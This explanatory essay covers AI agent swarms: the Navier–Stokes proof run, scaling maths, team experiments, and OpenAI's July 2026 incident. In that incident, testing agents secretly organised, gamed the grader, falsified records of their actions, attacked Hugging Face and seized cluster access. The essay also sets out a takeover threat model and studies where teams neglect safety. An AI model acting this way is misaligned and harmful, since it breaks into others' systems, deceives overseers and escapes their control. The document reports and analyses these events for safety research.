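The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens for the Navier–Stokes problem and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 of them ran the whole time, each wrote an average of about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. They wrote about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message they sent, so they mostly worked alone and reported to one another now and then.

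The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, compares the 130 billion tokens to 4,000 years of full-time thought by one person. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars". That fits the programmer Simon Willison's calculation that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes.

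### Whether it took 10,000

OpenAI has never run the same problem with fewer agents, because runs of this size are expensive. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well. Brown gave most of the credit to the model and said, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

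Brown's impression deserves some weight, since he has spent years on this kind of work and has little reason to play it down, but it is not a measurement. According to 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, a Chinese report on Brown's interview with Patel, Brown had noticed that the mathematics problems AI could solve were getting about ten times harder each year, judged by how long they take people. On that trend, AI would have solved its first Millennium problem around 2028. It did so about two years earlier, and the huge number of agents could be part of the reason.

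The Euler proof is only weak evidence about the returns to adding agents. A hundred agents worked on it for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, while 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours, which is 176 times as many. But the problems were different and the model improved between them, so we can't tell what a hundred agents would have done with Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI's next big release in mathematics also leaves the question open. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026) reports that three of the manuscripts contained a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) says that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.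 The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven with very little steering, which supports Brown's view that the model matters most. But a single prompt can start one agent or thousands, so we can't tell from the number of prompts how many agents worked on each problem.

*A Modest Proposal*, a blog post published the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, argues that mathematicians who use AI agents should have to describe their methods as fully as experimental scientists do, including the prompts and the training data. If companies also published the number of agents and the results of smaller runs, it would be much easier to tell what the extra agents contribute.

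### The chance that somebody succeeds

Some simple mathematics shows when large numbers should help. Suppose each agent works alone and has a chance p of solving the problem. The chance that one agent fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent agents all fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Chance for one agent | With 100 agents | With 10,000 agents |
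|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Ten thousand tries almost guarantee at least one success if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, but they will almost certainly all fail if each has a 1 in a million chance. The table also shows why a better model can matter. If training raises p from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, one new agent is as useful as a thousand old ones.

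The calculation only works if somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Lean can check a proof, but the checks for most other work are less reliable. Suppose a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, and p is 1 in 1,000. Ten thousand attempts will produce about 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones that pass, so an approved answer picked at random has only a 9% chance of being right. Extra attempts help least with questions such as how to end a war, where nobody can check an answer before trying it.

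Copies of a model also don't fail independently. They learned from the same data, so if one copy overlooks the right approach, the rest may well overlook it too. Let b be the chance that the model has a blind spot that makes the problem impossible for every copy, and let q be each copy's chance if it doesn't. The formula becomes

$$(1-b)\left(1-(1-q)^n\right)$$

With b at 90% and q at 1 in 100, one agent's overall chance is 1 in 1,000, as in the top row of the table. But 100 agents now have a 6.3% chance, and 10,000 have only a 10% chance. The last 9,900 agents add less than four percentage points, and a million more would add practically nothing.

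Communication can have the opposite effect. Suppose a proof needs three separate ideas, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each one. An agent working alone has a 1 in a million chance of finding all three, so 10,000 isolated agents will probably fail. If the agents share what they find, each idea has to be found only once. A hundred agents then have about a 25% chance of finding all three, and 10,000 will almost certainly find them.

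That is a very large difference, and OpenAI may have benefited from it when it passed ideas between groups. The size of the difference depends on the agents recognising a good idea when they see one, and on their being able to find each idea without the others. If nobody could look for the third idea before understanding the first two, sharing would still help, but the search would take longer.

### Why ten thousand agents aren't ten thousand times as fast

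Extra agents can also save time on work that a single agent would finish eventually. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives an upper limit on how much. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in order, then n workers can speed up the whole job by at most

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

*Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* applies the law to AI agents doing a job that is 5% serial. The job can't go more than 20 times as fast, however many agents share the other 95%, because the serial part alone takes a twentieth of the original time.

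Real teams lose time in other ways. Two agents may do the same work without knowing it, or one may not know something that another has already learned. Economists summarise these losses in a number called λ, where n workers finish a job about n<sup>λ</sup> times as fast as one. A λ of 1 would mean no losses. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Understanding AI quotes, estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and about the same for human teams.

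| Agents | Limit with 5% serial work | Speed-up if λ = 0.5 | Speed-up if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 10 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 631 |

The last row is speculative, because Ord's estimate may not hold for so many agents or for a newer model. If it does, the 88-hour run did as much work as one copy of the model would have done in one to six years, assuming one copy could keep track of its work for that long. The other agents would then mostly have made the work finish sooner.

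Brown describes groups of agents in much the same way. A model generally gives better answers the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running many agents in parallel finishes the thinking sooner, though less efficiently, because no single agent has all the information. If one agent could eventually have done the job, it makes some sense to give the model nearly all the credit. In practice the group adds more than that suggests, because nobody would leave an agent running for six years when a better model will be out within months.

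### Experiments with smaller teams

Nobody has published a controlled test with 10,000 agents, but there are many with up to about 100. Kim and colleagues, whose equal-budget tests on financial research and a crafting game were described earlier, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Some teams had a coordinator, some had agents that talked to one another directly, some had both, and some had agents that worked separately. All had the same tools and instructions. Stronger models scored better on average under every design.

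Researchers at Stanford tried something similar with four models and two sets of multi-step reasoning problems. The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that, with equal computing power, a single agent nearly always did at least as well as a team. The researchers attribute this to information being lost each time one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the text the agents had to read, and when the underlying model was weaker.

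The loss of information can be severe. Anthropic gave teams of four agents a decision to make. The evidence they shared pointed to the wrong choice, and only one or a few of the agents knew the crucial facts. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right, while teams from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs. The exception was Anthropic's Mythos 5, whose teams were right about 85% of the time, and nobody seems to know why.

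Larger groups can have trouble agreeing. In a game designed by researchers connected with NTT Research and Harvard, each agent sees part of a national flag, and the group has to work out which country it belongs to. Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that 16 agents did best. Smaller groups couldn't gather enough evidence, and larger ones split into opposing camps whose members kept confirming one another's guess. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar turning point in building web applications, where each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents, and more as the group grew beyond that. But token use is a measure of cost, and a company might pay for more tokens to get a better application.

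The results of all these tests are discouraging for very large groups, but results are more encouraging when each added agent comes with its own computing power. OpenAI compared one GPT-5.6 agent with teams of four on web research, computer security and command-line work, and also tried teams of 16 on the first two. The teams got better results in less time, but used more tokens. Anthropic tested up to 100 agents running Claude Opus 5.5, and Understanding AI reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

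That last result is probably the best evidence on the effect of using many agents, because it separates speed from ability, and on those tasks the extra agents added only speed. But a paper by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on some tasks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and on one task the single agent failed completely. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. A hard proof is that kind of task, so the Navier–Stokes run may have gained more from its extra agents than the Anthropic tests suggest.

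Many of the agents in these experiments had also never learned to work in a team. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) noted that many groups of agents relied on elaborate prompts, and predicted that this would change. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Brown said this was very difficult because the earlier models had learned to think alone, and incoming messages disrupted their reasoning. Anthropic says that agents can use one another well as tools, giving clear instructions and getting results back, but still struggle to treat one another as colleagues with their own goals. The older experiments may therefore be a better guide to how untrained teams perform than to what teams can achieve.

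### Naam's case and Google DeepMind's

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents mainly speeds up work and helps much less with harder problems. In the experiments he collected, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Forecasters who expect AI to improve itself explosively often assume far larger gains. The gap between their assumptions and the measured results is already wide at a hundred agents, and extending both curves to a billion agents widens it to many orders of magnitude. Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models would be unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless somebody finds much better ways to divide the work.

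Naam also cites a figure from OpenAI, where tokens per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. This doesn't show much about groups of agents, because AI experiments need chips and time to run, so more thinking wouldn't produce many more of them even if the agents cooperated perfectly. The rest of Naam's case fits the tests with up to 100 agents quite well. But extending the curves to a billion agents multiplies the number by ten million, and nobody knows what happens in between. Naam agrees that the data are thin and that the conclusion may need revising.

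Google DeepMind's researchers are more open to the idea that large numbers of agents could produce superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: bigger models, new kinds of AI, AI that improves itself, and very large collectives of agents. Several of these could happen at once. They expect the number of agents that people can afford to keep growing quickly. Better chips (about 1.5×), more spending (2.5×) and more efficient methods (3×) have together multiplied effective computing roughly tenfold each year. If this continues for ten years, effective computing will grow ten-billionfold.

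Even without any growth in spending, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, a repeat of a $5 million run would cost

$$\frac{\$5{,}000{,}000}{4^6} \approx \$1{,}200$$

after six years, and about $5 after ten. Anyone could then afford the computing power that went into the Navier–Stokes proof, though by that time mathematicians would presumably want it for other problems.

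The two positions are closer than they look, because growth this fast could make up for steep diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same amount of ability. The second ten thousand agents would then add very little, but if computing power grew tenfold each year, ability would still rise by the same amount each year. If the gains stop at some number, which Naam thinks is possible, more agents won't help until someone finds a better way to organise them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that forecasting the speed of automated research requires knowing how quickly technology improves our ability to use a lot of research effort at once, which the usual models leave out.

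A large group of agents can also make AI more capable by speeding up AI research. The agents themselves get no cleverer, but the next model arrives sooner. Brown thinks a threefold speed-up is possible and would already be enormous, but he doesn't expect a hundredfold one soon, because researchers have to train a model and study it before they know what to try next. Mathematics has no such delays, so it suits 10,000 agents unusually well.

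The Navier–Stokes run is therefore limited evidence for the collective route. The agents beat generations of mathematicians at one problem, but a superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues use the term, would have to beat large groups of experts at nearly everything. The run does show that a group can grow to 10,000 agents and still produce an extraordinary result, which most people would not have expected from Naam's curves. If OpenAI published the agents' messages, researchers might be able to tell whether the decisive ideas came from one agent or had to pass through many.

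### Copies and differently built models

Agents could also add more to a group if they were less alike. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from a single superintelligent one. Much of their evidence comes from the history of science. For decades most doctors thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept looking, and in the 1980s they showed that bacteria were the cause. If everyone had trusted the early evidence equally, nobody would have kept looking.

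Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make agents differ. Developers can increase the randomness in a model's output, so that two copies choose different words and their answers diverge. They can give copies different roles, such as asking one to think like an economist and another like a political theorist. Or they can use models with different training data or a different internal design. Only using different models is likely to fill gaps in knowledge left by training, because a copy that criticises another copy's work usually has the same gaps.

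The earlier example with a blind spot shows how much this could be worth. Ten thousand copies of one model had a 10% chance, because there was a 90% chance that none of them could solve the problem. Replace them with a thousand copies each of ten models, and suppose that each model has its own 90% chance of a blind spot. The chance that at least one model is free of it is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

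and a thousand copies of that model will almost certainly succeed. In reality the blind spots would overlap, since AI companies train on much of the same text, so the true figure would be lower. The other nine models might also be much worse than the best one. Varied groups have to notice the right answer, too. Azhar and Warren mention an earlier test in which blending several models' answers kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model.

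OpenAI's agents all ran on versions of one model, so a group of near-copies can produce a breakthrough. Singer and Garzino Demo go too far if they mean that breakthroughs need differently built models. Still, the run had some of the variety they recommend. OpenAI gave its groups opposite goals, encouraged them to try different approaches, and kept them apart for a while before sharing their ideas. The method behind the proof also came from two mathematicians who had worked for years in a way most of their colleagues did not, much like the doctors who kept looking for bacteria.

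For many purposes, the best group might combine several strong models, kept separate enough that they don't all settle on the first promising idea. Such a group could be harder to coordinate than copies of one model. In the Navier–Stokes run, people still decided which problem to work on and when to share ideas between groups. Two months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had organised themselves into teams without anyone asking them to.

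## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI let the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem message one another. Two months earlier, in July 2026, it had tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. It intended each of them to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. In less than a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files and organised themselves into teams. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models.

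Much of the evidence comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) on the same day as the report.

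### How the group formed

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw is not serious enough. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

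On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a place to leave a request for help, and other agents soon found it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of the new arrivals wrote, "We've found other agents!" OpenAI thinks this habit came from training. It had taught its models to work in teams on some tasks, and they began to look for teammates on other tasks without permission.

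| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave one another messages, and an OpenAI team notices some of this late in the month |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy use by agents causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the affected system, which also erases the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in a new round of tests set up another message board |
| 9 July | A coordinator begins to assign work |
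| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others join in |
| 12 July | Many agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and discover that its agents were behind the attack |

### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after an agent opened the message board, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, meaning the amount of computing it could use before its run ended. The first agent sent it detailed notes and let it take over. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

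However, it shared command with other agents. It sent only about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and others led the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing files and tools. An agent could own a shared file or tool, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped answering and its file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to restore the file, because only the owner was supposed to do that. The teammate checked how others had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate.

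The rules sometimes worked less well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then took their silence for agreement. Another complained that a team kept ignoring its requests to pause. After an agent accidentally posted under someone else's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. Even so, one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking it.

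Some experiments were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to report back but never did, and the others warned everyone not to repeat its experiment.

To see why this matters, suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing its own task. An experiment would end its run but raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The expected change in the number of tasks passed is

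$$200 \times 0.01 - 0.05 = 1.95$$

An agent that cared only about its own task would refuse, while a single agent in charge of all the tasks would accept at once. The numbers are invented. So the volunteers are some evidence that the agents had started to act for the group, though weaker evidence than they seem, because many of them believed they had already spoiled their own chances and had almost nothing to lose. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, also told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* about an agent that invented one of these experiments, inspired others to try it, and backed out when its own turn came.

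### What they achieved and what they got wrong

The group spent most of its effort finding a way to fool the test's automatic grader. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some information about the grader only became available after an agent had finished its task and its run was over, so that agent could not use the information but could arrange for the others to receive it.

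The agents also built shared tools and improved on one another's methods. At least a dozen helped develop ways of falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified passages. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small trials.

Within hours of the first message, the group had a method for producing the correct answer to any task, including the impossible ones. But the agents had read the published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found each answer. They spent days trying to get past that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

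This belief was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, and it never learned its score. Working as a group probably reinforced the mistake. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so they were likely to misread the description in the same way. New agents also adopted the conclusion from earlier agents' notes, which spread errors as efficiently as discoveries.

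The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same mistake. Early accounts, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, described an AI that was looking for the answers to its test, and the journalist behind Platformer later admitted to having had this wrong. The agents mainly hoped to learn more about the grader. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason, 89 mentioned solutions or other agents' records, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. (An AI model sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully.)

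### How it ended and what the investigators could not see

The attack faded partly by accident. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents had found nothing useful about the grader and were already much less active when Hugging Face locked them out. Some noticed that they had lost access. One decided to wait until the service recovered, and another posted on the message board that its login no longer worked.

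Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Cotra told Patel that, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents running a different model found the old messages that day and completed a project the earlier group had left unfinished.

Wijk and colleagues believe their data covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover what happened afterwards or how training had produced the behaviour. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

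The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search and summarise them. The same model had run the other 5% of the agents in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators warn that this may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They can't rule out that the model misled them on purpose. The accounts of the agents' motives depend much more on the model's judgement than the message counts or the fact of the break-in do.

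### The six tests

The group's results on the six tests are mixed. On breadth, its members could write software, run experiments, manage other agents and forecast, though rather badly, when their machines would reset. Nearly all of this served one purpose in one field, and nobody knows how well the group would have done at medicine or law.

The swarm was only partly unified. Once an agent had confirmed a way into Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined the attack, much as if a single agent had changed its plan. But some refused, and others interfered with each other. OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". When the coordinators disappeared on 12 July, no other agent successfully took their place, whereas a well-run company would have appointed new managers. For a few days, the swarm seems to have come close to being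 a group agent, with a shared goal, a shared (and false) belief and the ability to act on both.

The agents' goal came from the test, but they pursued it against the wishes of the people who had set it. Under the instructions, only the intended flaw counted, and many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. When one route failed, they looked for another. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting logins and other resources for the group. The essayist Venkatesh Rao points out that the agents clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, their own organisation, but that nobody has shown they invented their own ultimate goal.

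The agents knew that they were in a test, that a program would grade them, that their budgets would run out and that other copies were running. They often tried to get around automatic security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. This is somewhat reassuring, though a human investigator would read the same records that the agents learned to falsify.

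On 11 July the agents went from their first successful break-in to running commands on Hugging Face's servers in about half a day. Hugging Face locked them out two days later, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. People could have responded sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI has monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it was not using them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in.

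Nobody tried to stop the whole group until 19 July, and OpenAI reports no resistance when its staff then began to shut down the tests. It is more worrying that a new group had formed earlier in the month after the old one was lost. After the outage, OpenAI closed a route that agents had been using and unknowingly erased their messages. About a day after testing resumed, new agents had built another message board, and the one that started it apparently didn't know of any other. A botnet needs its operators to rebuild it after a police raid, but these agents tended to form groups on their own, so removing one group did not stop similar agents in a similar position from forming another.

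### Halfway to a takeover, or a job taken too far

Cotra later wrote that, in her personal view, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was measuring from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its work would pass. Since then, agents had become far more ambitious and far better at working together and falsifying records.

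She thinks another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and in August she expected leading agents to be able to do this within about six months. They could then disable the systems that look for them and recruit newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents might gradually gain control of the company. If governments and armies depended on the same models by then, the agents might be able to take power by force.

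"Halfway" is hard to defend as a measurement because there is no agreed scale and the second half could be much harder than the first. To take over, a group of agents would have to hide from people for months, which these agents hardly attempted, and have a goal that still mattered to them after the test. But Cotra is right that the incident was a step towards takeover. Few people would have predicted in early 2026 that agents without permission to communicate would set up a working organisation within a day.

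Others see a more ordinary failure. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American in July that the incident was not really a case of "running amok". Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". FAI's August commentary, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), takes its title from a term for the kind of accident that complicated systems are bound to have sooner or later. According to Rao's summary, the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that OpenAI put unusually persistent agents with reduced safeguards into a badly isolated system.

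On this reading, the agents were merely too persistent at their assigned job. Good evidence suggests that the set-up mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to break into computer systems during the same test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

This reading is right about where the goal came from, and better security would probably have prevented the attack. But persistence doesn't explain why an agent would end its own run to help strangers. OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed: cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking over goals from one another. The last two can only happen in a group. An assigned goal isn't necessarily safe either, since an agent that will break into another company to pass a test is dangerous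 regardless of who set it.

Woodward and Carreira also spoke before the August reports, when most people still thought that one agent or a few had been involved.

### Whether teams are less safe than single agents

We can't tell from the incident how much the group changed its members' behaviour, because nobody ran the same test with agents that really were alone. Controlled experiments can measure this effect. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running the same model on the same jobs, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

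In one job, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and every missed case is fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 people, which costs on average

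$$\frac{27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

Nobody could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget. A program within the budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

Each team had eight programmers and a manager who split up the work. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models, the teams' programs missed about 16 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's safety when working alone is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a team,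 and a stronger model isn't reliably better.

Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on diffusion of responsibility. This is the psychologists' term for what happens when everyone in a crowd leaves it to someone else to help. Members of a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a problem if they found one, since it usually lay outside their own part. Over all five models, single agents had an average lead of 24.1 points on the sepsis job. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the lead shrank to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours account for

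$$\frac{24.1 - 3.9}{24.1} \approx 84\%$$

of it. This is a statistical link and doesn't prove the cause, and it was much weaker for the news recommender. It does fit what helped. Group chats and having agents review one another's work made no reliable difference. The best remedy combined a written safety document with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. Teams with both caught about as many sepsis cases as single agents did.

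All the agents in those teams worked for the same customer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person and have to share something, such as a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with one agent that served everybody. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of the best possible outcome.

| What people shared | One agent for everyone | An agent each, able to talk |
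|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% |

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never did anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% when the number sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen. In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the separate agents honoured one person's special request about half as often as a single agent did. More than half of the Claude teams made at least one unfounded claim about somebody.

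No single remedy worked everywhere. A team lead helped a lot with the computing budget but hardly at all with group orders, where stopping an agent from placing the order until it had read its messages worked much better. Clearer instructions raised the clinic's score to 95.3%, above the single agent's score. These experiments measured poor coordination rather than harmful intent, and in most of them the remedy only had to make the agents pay attention to something they already had a reason to care about.

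The agents that attacked Hugging Face were organised, with leaders, shared documents and rules, but no one was responsible for safety. Wijk and colleagues found at most six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the attack, and none of those agents did. One reasoned that its task didn't include reporting exposed passwords, which is very similar to what Srinivasan and colleagues saw in their teams. Another agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

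The vetoes show that the group could sometimes restrain itself. When one agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to private data, another objected that this would manipulate a real person. The first agent dropped the idea, but both stayed in the attack.

Someone designing a team of agents can include a safety lead, but Paliskara and colleagues point out that groups that form by themselves may not have one. The safeguards then have to be in each agent or in the systems around it. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. For the most severe alerts, its staff are now expected to pause the agents unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.
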